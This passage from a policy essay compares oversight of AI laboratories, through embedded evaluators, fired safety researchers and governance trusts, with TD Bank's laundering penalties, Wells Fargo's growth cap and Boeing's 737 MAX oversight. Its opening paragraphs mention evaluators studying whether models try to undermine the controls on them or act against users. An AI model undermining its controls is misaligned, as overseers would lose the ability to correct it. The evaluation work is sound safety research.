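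Access at OpenAI is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. The team will look at training, testing and use inside the company. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

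By early December Apollo was in a public dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to say whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. Apollo could complain openly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, the public might have seen only a thin report some months later.

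Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some laboratory staff. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards that apply to financial auditors.

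Resident evaluators have less authority than bank examiners, whom a bank can't send home and whose employer can punish the bank. METR's findings in November show that evaluators without such authority can still embarrass a company and perhaps prompt it to correct its public statements. But they can't order the company to hire more safety researchers or give those researchers more chips.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

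Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

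The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher whose job includes briefing outsiders can still tell them something that the company's rules forbid. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and working on safety does not give an employee a general right to share them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment, while the researchers' work included finding faults in OpenAI's models. Whatever the investigation found, other employees may have become more cautious because they could see that they might lose their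 jobs over contact with an evaluator.

Every oversight function inside a company has this weakness. A larger budget doesn't remove it, because even the best-funded safety researcher has a manager who can dismiss them. Clear rules can reduce the danger. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, published the following month, include a section on discussions with employees. Such rules help most if they state in advance what staff may say, and if someone other than their managers settles disputes.

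### What the foundation and the trust can do

Both companies have a body above their managers that is supposed to put the public's interest before profit. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The Foundation's safety committee can also hold back a model. Like a safety framework, that power can force spending on safety, because managers have to satisfy the committee before they can release the model. It does less to protect research that no release depends on, such as the Superalignment team's long-term work.

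The power to dismiss executives is also hard to use, as Altman's return in 2023 showed. Directors who want to raise a safety budget would first need to know that requests for chips had been refused, and would then usually have to persuade the chief executive.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar role. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, and under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, they can eventually elect a majority of its board. They can therefore choose directors who care about safety, and the board can question the budget or replace the chief executive. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with commentary from the trustees. But electing directors doesn't let the trustees control how Anthropic divides its compute from week to week.

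Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Public shareholders will be able to compare its results with its rivals' every quarter, which may make spending to guard against rare disasters harder to defend. The Trust offers some protection because shareholders can't elect the whole board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

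## Banks: compliance budgets under penalties and growth limits

Bank regulators have far more power than the evaluators inside AI companies. US regulators can fine a bank, order it to fix specific problems, and stop it from growing until it has fixed them. In October 2024 they did all three to TD Bank, which is part of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank and the tenth largest bank in the United States.

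That month TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money (moving criminal income through ordinary accounts to hide its source) and to neglecting its controls against laundering. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the largest bank in US history to plead guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The agreed statement of facts in the plea describes how the bank had set its compliance budget, in detail that companies seldom reveal.

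### A budget that stayed flat while the bank grew

US banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Large banks use software that applies rules, called scenarios, to their customers' transactions. One scenario might flag an account that receives $50,000 in cash and sends it abroad the same day. Employees review each alert. Adding a scenario usually means more alerts and more hours of work, so the compliance budget limits how much crime a bank can find.

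TD's senior executives had a rule, which they called the "flat cost paradigm", that every department's budget should stay the same from year to year. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, the bank spent less on its US money-laundering controls in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. Compliance work grows with the number of transactions. If transactions rise by 10 per cent a year and the budget stays flat, after three years the bank has 25 per cent less to spend on checking each one.

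The group's chief anti-money-laundering officer set the budget within this rule, and the officer responsible for US compliance needed the chief's approval for the US budget and for every hire. Both sometimes listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2019 the chief officer wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed roughly the same.

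That August, several compliance executives met to plan the next year's spending and looked for projects to postpone. They postponed one that would have made new scenarios easier to develop, because new scenarios would mean "new data and a lot of work effort". The bank never completed the project. From 2014 to 2022, TD added no scenarios and removed at least nine.

The software also did not check whole types of payment, including most cheques and all the automated domestic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92 per cent of transactions unchecked, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Many of these carried little risk, but three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and five TD employees helped one of them.

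Even where TD monitored payments, the monitoring could be useless. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These scenarios flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in any 30 days, so hardly anyone could trigger an alert. The following year, TD executives told their regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

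Staff shortages made things worse. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", the chief officer responded in part by looking for ways to make the reviews less rigorous. For much of the period, one employee handled all the requests to close suspicious retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whom the bank had already decided to drop received more than $5 billion while their accounts were still open.

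FinCEN found that TD had knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers" on these controls, or roughly a tenth as much. The bank neither admitted nor denied this part of the findings, and FinCEN's public order doesn't include the peers' budgets.

TD had plenty of warning. In 2013 regulators fined it $37.5 million for failing to report a fraud, and FinCEN's director criticised its poorly resourced staff. Over the next decade, regulators, consultants and the bank's own internal auditors repeatedly found faults in its monitoring. The auditors, the third of the three lines described earlier, did their job in this respect, and the bank's boards heard about their findings. But the bank had to pay for the repairs out of the flat budget.

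### The penalties and the conditions

TD agreed to pay about $3.09 billion. The Justice Department took $1.89 billion and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took $450 million. FinCEN set a $1.3 billion penalty but reduced it to $757 million by crediting TD for some of its payments to the other two agencies. Because these three sums add up to the total, the Federal Reserve's $123.5 million penalty must overlap with them.

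The total equals about 16 months of the US bank's profits at the 2023 rate. TD also had to accept outside supervision of its repairs, including by a monitor whom FinCEN appointed for four years.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also imposed a less familiar restriction, a limit on growth. The combined assets of TD's two US banks, averaged over two quarters, may not exceed their level of 30 September 2024, which was $434 billion. The limit stays in force until the banks have met every condition that requires action. If they miss the agreed deadline, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7 per cent, or about $30 billion, and can repeat this every year that they remain in breach, so three maximum cuts would shrink them by about a fifth.

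The order also restricts other things the business side wants. TD needs the OCC's consent to open any branch or enter a new market. Before its US banks pay a dividend to their parent, their boards have to certify that the repair has enough money and staff, and justify the amount. This comes close to ring-fenced spending, although the OCC didn't name a sum. A fixed sum would have been easier to check, but TD could have stopped spending once it reached that sum, even if the work needed more.

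Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, blamed the limit on TD's "persistent prioritization of growth over controls" (OCC, 2024).

### Why a growth limit works differently from a fine

The threat of a fine may discourage a bank from neglecting compliance, but the bank can still rationally take the risk. Suppose it saves $250 million a year on compliance for ten years and expects a 50 per cent chance of a $3 billion fine at the end. It saves $2.5 billion, against an expected fine of $1.5 billion. The executives who made the savings may also have retired by then. Once paid, the fine gives the bank no further reason to fix its compliance failures quickly, because the amount is the same whether the repairs take two years or ten.

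A growth limit costs almost nothing on the first day and more every year. Published figures allow a rough estimate for TD. In 2023 its main US bank earned $2.3 billion on assets of $367 billion, or about 0.63 per cent. If TD's US assets would otherwise have grown by 5 per cent a year from $434 billion, and the additional assets had earned the same return, the limit would cost this much:

| Year under the limit | Profit lost that year | Profit lost so far |
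| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $70 million | $70 million |
| 3 | $350 million | $630 million |
| 5 | $670 million | $1.8 billion |
| 7 | $1.0 billion | $3.7 billion |

On these assumptions, the limit's total cost would not exceed the fine until the seventh year. A bank that expected to finish quickly would therefore fear the fine more. But finishing sooner would not reduce TD's fine, while avoiding the seventh year of the limit would save it about $1 billion.

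The OCC's order changes the argument over the compliance budget. Under the flat-cost rule, a head of TD's branch network who wanted to open 20 branches in Florida would have competed with the compliance department for money, and any new checks at the counter would have annoyed her customers. Under the order, she would need the OCC's consent to open the branches, and if the bank were already at its limit, it would have no room for the loans they would make. She would then have a reason to want more compliance staff, even at some cost to her own budget. An AI company's safety framework similarly holds up a release until the safeguards are ready, but the company can rewrite its framework, which TD can't do with the OCC's order.

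A growth limit puts no pressure on a bank that doesn't want to grow, or on one that still has room under the limit. TD planned to reduce its US assets by about 10 per cent, partly by selling bonds that earned little, so that it could go on lending to customers. At a growth rate of 5 per cent, that would give it about two years before it reached the limit again. Selling assets has its own costs, but it delays the limit's effect on lending. The limit also covers only the two US banks. TD Bank Group (2024) told investors that its Canadian business and its investment bank, TD Securities, could still expand.

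### What TD has spent and changed

TD Bank Group began expanding its compliance department before the plea, while the investigations were under way, and nearly doubled the department's staff in the six months to May 2024. By October it had added more than 700 specialists and 40 new leaders, replaced the head of US compliance and created a board committee on compliance. These changes came before the growth limit, so the limit can't have caused them, although the bank may have expected tough terms. Regulators had also, in effect, limited the bank's growth in 2023, when it gave up a $13.4 billion takeover of the US bank First Horizon because it didn't know when they would approve the deal.

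The spending continued under the order. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that TD spent $561 million on the US repairs in fiscal 2026, about a quarter of what the main US bank had earned in 2023. TD expects to spend $350 million to $400 million the following year and to complete management's part of the work during 2027. More of the effort will go into checking that the changes work and last, so the limit is likely to remain for at least three years.

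Leo Salom, who runs TD's US business, said the programme was in "a much stronger place" than a year earlier, with better data and technology. The figures in the bank's own assessment are for inputs and don't show how much criminal money TD now stops. Comparing the share of transactions the software now checks with the earlier public figure of 8 per cent would be a start. The number of reports to FinCEN would be less useful, because a bank can raise it by reporting harmless customers.

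The expected fall in spending, of between 29 and 38 per cent, may simply reflect the end of temporary work to install new software and review years of old transactions. But the group is also cutting costs generally, and has beaten its savings target by almost 90 per cent, partly by using fewer outside contractors. An outsider can't tell from these totals whether the compliance department will keep enough permanent staff.

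Meanwhile, TD's US profits were growing rapidly as of August 2026, and the bank wanted to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators agreed (Place, 2026, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*). A bank can evidently become more profitable without becoming larger, by replacing low-yielding assets with higher-yielding ones. That helps customers who need loans, but it makes the growth limit less painful than its critics and supporters tend to assume.

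### Wells Fargo's seven years

Wells Fargo had a growth limit for much longer. In 2016 regulators revealed that its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The retail bank's risk officer reported to the executive who ran it, who was also responsible for the sales targets the officer was supposed to check.

Wells Fargo's first penalties came to $185 million, less than 1 per cent of a year's profit. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017, which Legal Dive gives as $1.95 trillion. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to strengthen its board's oversight and its risk management, put the changes into practice, and get an outside review of them. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years.

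The bank's chief executive said it employed about 10,000 more people in risk and control work than in 2018 and spent about $2.5 billion more a year on it. No AI company is known to have added nearly as many people to its safety department. But the bank was also under other regulatory orders at the time, so the growth limit can't be credited with the bank's whole increase.

Wells Fargo expected the limit to reduce its 2018 profit by only $300 million to $400 million. The later cost was much higher. Bank of America, a competitor of similar size, increased its assets by about 43 per cent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. If Wells Fargo had grown steadily by the same percentage over that period, it would have had $840 billion more in assets at the end and $420 billion more on average. At a return of 1 per cent, close to what it earned on its existing assets, it gave up about $29 billion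 in profit over the seven years, or about $15 billion at half that return.

The comparison is crude because a bank recovering from a scandal would probably have lost some business anyway, and Wells Fargo chose to sell several divisions. But even the lower estimate is nearly five times the roughly $3.2 billion the bank paid over the same sales practices in 2016 and in a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department and the securities regulator.

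The growth in lost profit may also explain why the repair took so long. In the first year, the lost profit was far below the $2.5 billion a year that the bank later spent on additional controls, so an executive who looked only at that year's accounts would have had little reason to hurry. In the seventh year, the missing assets might have earned more than $4 billion even at the lower return, so the repair was clearly worth its cost. A limit with a stronger early effect might work faster, and the OCC's power to make TD shrink adds some early pressure.

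Growth limits don't guarantee good conduct. In December 2022 the US consumer finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion in penalties and compensation for mistreating customers with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. Some of that conduct had continued well after the bank's growth limit began in 2018. The authorities can also find it awkward to keep a limit on a bank the public needs. In April 2020, when the government wanted banks to lend to small businesses during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve stopped counting those loans towards Wells Fargo's limit.

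US aviation regulators later put a similar limit on an aircraft maker's output.

### Whether strong risk departments reduce risk

All this assumes that a stronger oversight function makes a bank safer. The best-known test is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), in which Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They used annual reports and other public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was.

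Four of the index's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was a senior executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are the banking experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. The index therefore measures the risk officer's rank and the board's attention to risk, but not how many people work in the risk department.

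Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. Their shares also fell less on the worst trading days, which is a measure of tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

A risk officer's effect is hard to isolate because careful banks may choose strong officers. A board that dislikes risky mortgages might avoid them and also appoint a respected, well-paid risk officer. The bank would then survive the crisis with small losses, but it would have done so with a weaker officer too. A comparison between banks would wrongly attribute those small losses to the officer instead of the board's caution.

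Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a bank's permanent level of caution can't explain a fall in losses after it strengthened its risk department. But a new chief executive might make the bank more cautious and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. A convincing test would need cases where banks strengthened their risk departments for reasons unrelated to their appetite for risk. The study is good evidence that stronger risk departments are associated with lower losses, but weaker evidence that they cause them.

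Another study of the crisis, by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), found that banks did better if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. The study has the same weakness, since a cautious board is more likely to want its own source of information.

Both studies concern losses that fall on the bank. A bad mortgage costs its lender money, so a persuasive risk officer can appeal to the chief executive's self-interest. Laundered money, by contrast, brings the bank deposits and fees, and most of the harm falls on people outside it, at least until the bank is prosecuted. A respected risk officer might therefore have prevented fewer of TD's failures than these results suggest. For the same reason, the results may overstate how much safety teams at AI companies can prevent.

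### Box-ticking, cost to customers and lack of authority

Bankers have long complained that supervisors reward paperwork, though a compliance department can hold every required meeting, write every policy and still miss criminals. TD's record supports part of this complaint. The Department of Justice accepted that elements of the bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper", including its written policies and a qualified compliance officer. A consultant had also told the bank in 2019 that outdated settings produced so many alerts that staff had trouble concentrating on dangerous customers. If TD had increased its compliance budget without changing those settings, the money could have gone to hiring people to clear useless alerts faster.

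But TD's largest failure was that 92 per cent of transactions never produced alerts, which neither less paperwork nor better judgement about alerts could have fixed. The OCC's remedy also goes beyond counting documents, because TD has to pay an outside consultant to examine the whole programme. The consultant must give the report to the OCC at the same time as the board, so the bank's managers can't soften it first. The consultant could still tick boxes, but this arrangement makes it harder for TD to hide bad news.

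Growth limits and penalties can also hurt customers. A bank that can't grow may turn away depositors or lend less, and a bank that fears another penalty may close the accounts of people who have done nothing wrong. Monitoring software can flag someone for regularly sending money to relatives in a poor country. FinCEN noted in its order that closing an account isn't the only choice, since closer monitoring or restrictions on some services may be enough. Other banks can take customers whom a restricted bank has no room for, so a limit on one bank does much less harm than a limit on all of them, though a small town with a single branch is worse off.

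A third criticism is that compliance staff lack authority, however many a bank employs. In 2019 TD's analysts worked out how criminals were using its cards to withdraw money in Colombia. They recommended better training, an investigation into possible inside help, and new rules for opening accounts. Managers dropped the proposed changes because they would affect the "customer experience" and require more staff. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

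The US compliance officer didn't control the monitoring software either, because the people who ran it reported to the chief officer in Canada. But this lack of authority doesn't fully excuse the officer. As head of investigations in 2016, the same officer reported that the unit was more than a dozen people short, then recommended waiting to hire. FinCEN also found no sign that the officer ever complained to the boards about the reporting lines. Employees may stop making requests if they expect a refusal and their performance reviews praise low costs.

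The order requires the bank to give the compliance officer enough independence, authority and resources, and to get the OCC's consent before appointing a new one. That requirement alone doesn't make sales executives listen to the officer. The growth limit probably does more, because the officer can now tell them that refusing will keep the bank from growing. But this authority comes from the regulator, and the officer may lose it when the limit ends. A bank that wants to preserve it could raise the officer's rank and pay before then, both of which Ellul and Yerramilli measured.

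### Supervisors change direction

US bank supervision became lighter in 2025. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed to reserve formal criticisms mainly for practices that could seriously damage a bank's finances or had already broken a law. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to prioritise material financial risks over process and documentation. It also planned to cut the staff of its Washington supervision division by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

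These changes respond to the complaint about box-ticking. If examiners have less time, it makes sense for them to look first at what could cause a bank to fail. The danger is that weak controls often look like procedural problems until someone exploits them. In 2018 the OCC criticised TD for delays in its compliance technology, and linked those delays to nearly all the open problems in its programme. The delays did not threaten a large financial loss at the time. An examiner could still have raised them as a breach of the money-laundering rules, but only after establishing the breach.

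Regulators have also loosened some reporting duties. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies issued guidance that banks need not record their reasons each time they decide not to report a transaction. This saves time that staff could spend on real suspects, but it leaves auditors with fewer records of why a bank ignored a customer. But in August 2025 the president ordered regulators to act against banks that close accounts because of customers' politics or religion, so compliance staff now have to be ready to justify closing an account as well as keeping one open.

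None of this repealed the Bank Secrecy Act or removed the regulators' power to limit growth. But the OCC has considerable discretion over TD. It can suspend the asset limit temporarily in unusual circumstances, decides whether to order the bank to shrink, and must approve each of the 100 branches the bank wants. If it ties those approvals to progress on the repairs, the people who run the branches will keep pressing for the repairs to succeed. They will get much of the growth they wanted before the compliance department has finished its work if the OCC approves the branches regardless.

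## Boeing: safety staff under production pressure, and spending required by prosecutors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing employees had checked much of the aircraft's design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Congress has since tried to protect those employees, the FAA has limited how many 737s Boeing may build, and federal prosecutors have made the company spend a minimum sum on compliance, quality and safety.

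### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has to approve a new aircraft before US airlines can fly it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to people in the industry, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in other countries also delegate some of their checking.

In 2005 the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets FAA rules. At the time of the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorised representatives. An engineer could approve a landing gear test as the FAA's delegate and discuss her pay with a Boeing manager on the same day. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are at least employed by someone other than the company they assess.

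*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest public account of how this worked. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, who communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers. This spared the FAA many routine questions, but a concern raised within Boeing could fail to reach the agency.

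Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, about half of them engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX in 2013, or about a third, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

In 2016 one representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it later did in the crashes. Boeing reviewed the question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. According to the House committee, nobody passed the concern to the FAA. A larger oversight unit might not have helped, since the existing unit had already spotted the danger.

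### The survey and a rejected safety feature

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. The causes they described included heavy workloads and tight schedules. The survey also found that 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported such pressure.

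The people who answered may have been those with the most to complain about. But even if none of the other representatives had felt any pressure, 39 per cent of 520 is about 200 people, or about one in seven of the 1,500. The survey doesn't measure how often the pressure changed a decision. The committee sometimes writes in its summary that the representatives had experienced pressure, which is a stronger claim than "perceived potential" pressure.

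Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 per cent of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But an employee can know how to report it and still expect to suffer for doing so.

Boeing clearly put cost first in at least one design decision. Aircraft normally measure their speed with small tubes that sense air pressure. Boeing's 787 also had a backup called synthetic airspeed, which estimates speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle at which the wings meet the air. Engineers proposed adding synthetic airspeed to the 737 MAX early in its design. Managers refused because of the cost, and because the FAA might then have required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch after a few hours of training on a computer.

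The backup, synthetic airspeed, would have used the same kind of sensor that failed in the crashes, so losing the backup reading could have warned the crew that the sensor was faulty. The House committee thinks this warning might have helped the Lion Air pilots in the first crash. But the Ethiopian Airlines pilots worked out the fault without it and still lost control, so synthetic airspeed might not have saved either aircraft.

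### What the 2020 law changed

The FAA opened two investigations into Boeing's delegation programme, in June 2019 and March 2020. A letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cites a press report that the investigations concerned undue pressure on the representatives. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million for such pressure at Boeing's South Carolina factory, which is about 1 per cent of the list price of one 737 MAX.

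In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each person a large aircraft maker chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and assign FAA advisers whom those people can contact directly. The law forbids the company's supervisors to interfere with these people's work and sets fines for individual managers who do. It also limits the FAA's power to delegate decisions about critical new features before the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

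The representatives stayed on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported on whether the protections worked, after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that Boeing had reorganised how it managed the representatives, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

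A ban on interference works best when a manager orders an engineer to sign something. It is much harder to prove that an engineer got a smaller pay rise because she delayed a delivery.

### The limit on monthly output

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed the panel during assembly and refitted it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place, and Boeing could find no record of the removal. Later that month the FAA capped 737 MAX output at 38 a month.

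In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff and late parts were endangering quality, and recommended a temporary halt to production. When Congress later asked whether Boeing had responded by cutting output, Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, answered, "Sir, we did not change the production rate." Boeing kept producing as many as 52 aircraft a month until April 2019, after the second crash. The House committee found no evidence that these production problems caused either crash.

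The ratings agency Moody's estimated in 2019 that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX. At those margins, building 38 a month instead of 52 would cost it $168 million to $210 million a month. Like the growth limits on banks, a limit on production gives the sales side a reason to want the faults repaired, but the company loses money much sooner.

That holds only if Boeing could otherwise have built more. In 2024, when it also had a seven-week strike, it delivered 265 aircraft across all 737 versions, or about 22 a month, so the limit probably cost it little. Output reached 38 a month in 2025. The FAA then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). Boeing next plans to build 52 a month, in 2027 according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting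 ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that by then Boeing was taking longer than planned to reach a steady rate of 47 a month because it couldn't make wings fast enough. In September 2025 the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

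### The $455 million

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Two of its pilots had hidden MCAS's ability to operate at low speeds from the officials who set training requirements. Boeing admitted the facts, including that it had gained $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing built an adequate compliance programme. In May 2024 they decided that it hadn't, and two more agreements followed.

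| Agreement | Required spending on compliance and safety | Outside check | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021, deferred prosecution | No fixed sum | No monitor | Prosecutors declared a breach in May 2024 |
| July 2024, guilty plea | At least $455 million over three years | Independent monitor | A judge rejected the deal in December 2024 |
| May 2025, non-prosecution | At least $455 million | Compliance consultant | A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

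The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) puts the required spending at $455 million, although American Machinist's *Boeing's 737 MAX Plea Deal Approved* gives $445 million. Boeing had to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person who died.

This spending is only loosely ring-fenced. It can go to compliance, quality or safety programmes, and Boeing may count what it has spent since 24 July 2024, ten months before it signed the agreement. The agreement runs for two years from the later of the signing and the consultant's appointment, so it ends in May 2027 at the earliest. Over the 34 months from July 2024 to May 2027, the minimum spending averages about $160 million a year. That is 0.24 per cent of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion, and less than 0.2 per cent of its 2025 revenue of about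 $89 billion.

Boeing can count the cost of carrying out the consultant's recommendations toward the required spending, but not the consultant's fees. The spending clause doesn't require the money to be on top of what Boeing already planned to spend. For example, if Boeing already employed 1,000 quality inspectors at $150,000 a year each, and prosecutors accepted their salaries, it could count about $425 million by May 2027 without hiring anyone. Counting only spending above a baseline from the previous year's accounts would prevent this.

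Boeing must give prosecutors proof of its total spending at the start of the term and at least twice a year after that. The clause doesn't require an outside audit or publication, so the public can't check what Boeing has counted. But if Boeing deliberately gives false information or misses the minimum, prosecutors can declare a breach and revive the fraud case, and they alone decide whether a breach has occurred.

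### The families' objections and the prosecutors' reasons

Many of the victims' relatives wanted a trial. Daily Sabah's *US strikes deal letting Boeing avoid prosecution, DOJ says* reports that a lawyer for families and two senators urged the Justice Department not to abandon the case. The agreement spares Boeing a criminal conviction and replaces the independent monitor required by the 2024 plea deal with a consultant. Boeing had already broken an earlier agreement that depended on its promise to improve.

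Prosecutors usually sign such agreements before filing charges, so courts have no say over them (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). But the charge against Boeing had been before a court for four years, and lawyers for some families called the deal "unprecedented", according to American Machinist.

Prosecutors justified the settlement by saying that Boeing had made its compliance department more independent and capable, the FAA had committed to continued closer oversight, and the total fine was the highest the law allowed. They also said that the families of more than 100 victims supported the settlement or didn't oppose it. That count includes families who may not have wanted the settlement, and many other families may have opposed it.

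The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, though he doubted that the agreement secured enough accountability. A week later some of the families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, and the court set a hearing for 5 February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The agreement binds prosecutors even if a court refuses to dismiss the charge, so there may be no trial even if the families succeed.

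### Money without authority

The prosecutors' account of the 2024 breach is the best evidence on whether more spending would change Boeing's decisions. Boeing appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020 and took what prosecutors called considerable steps to strengthen the compliance department. In safety assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing repeatedly identified a danger in out-of-sequence work, which means finishing or correcting a job after the aircraft has moved down the line. Workers may then have to remove and refit parts, as they did with the door panel.

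The assessments warned that this could lead Boeing to deliver an unsafe aircraft. Senior executives still prioritised keeping aircraft moving through the factory over reducing such work. The compliance department took no part in the assessments, so it never examined the related risk that Boeing would give the FAA false records. A bigger budget could have paid for more assessments, but the executives could have overruled those too.

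Spending could do more to fix another failure. Employees at the South Carolina factory had stamped records to show that they had completed required steps when they hadn't. Prosecutors found that these employees didn't understand the stamping rules and that Boeing hadn't trained them effectively. Boeing could pay for better training without anyone having to overrule an executive.

The 2025 agreement does address authority by requiring that the executives in charge of anti-fraud compliance have enough resources and autonomy, and the right to report directly to the board. Boeing must also make compliance a factor in bonuses. But the clause on autonomy doesn't mention the engineers who act for the FAA, whose pay and job security the expert panel had worried about a year earlier.

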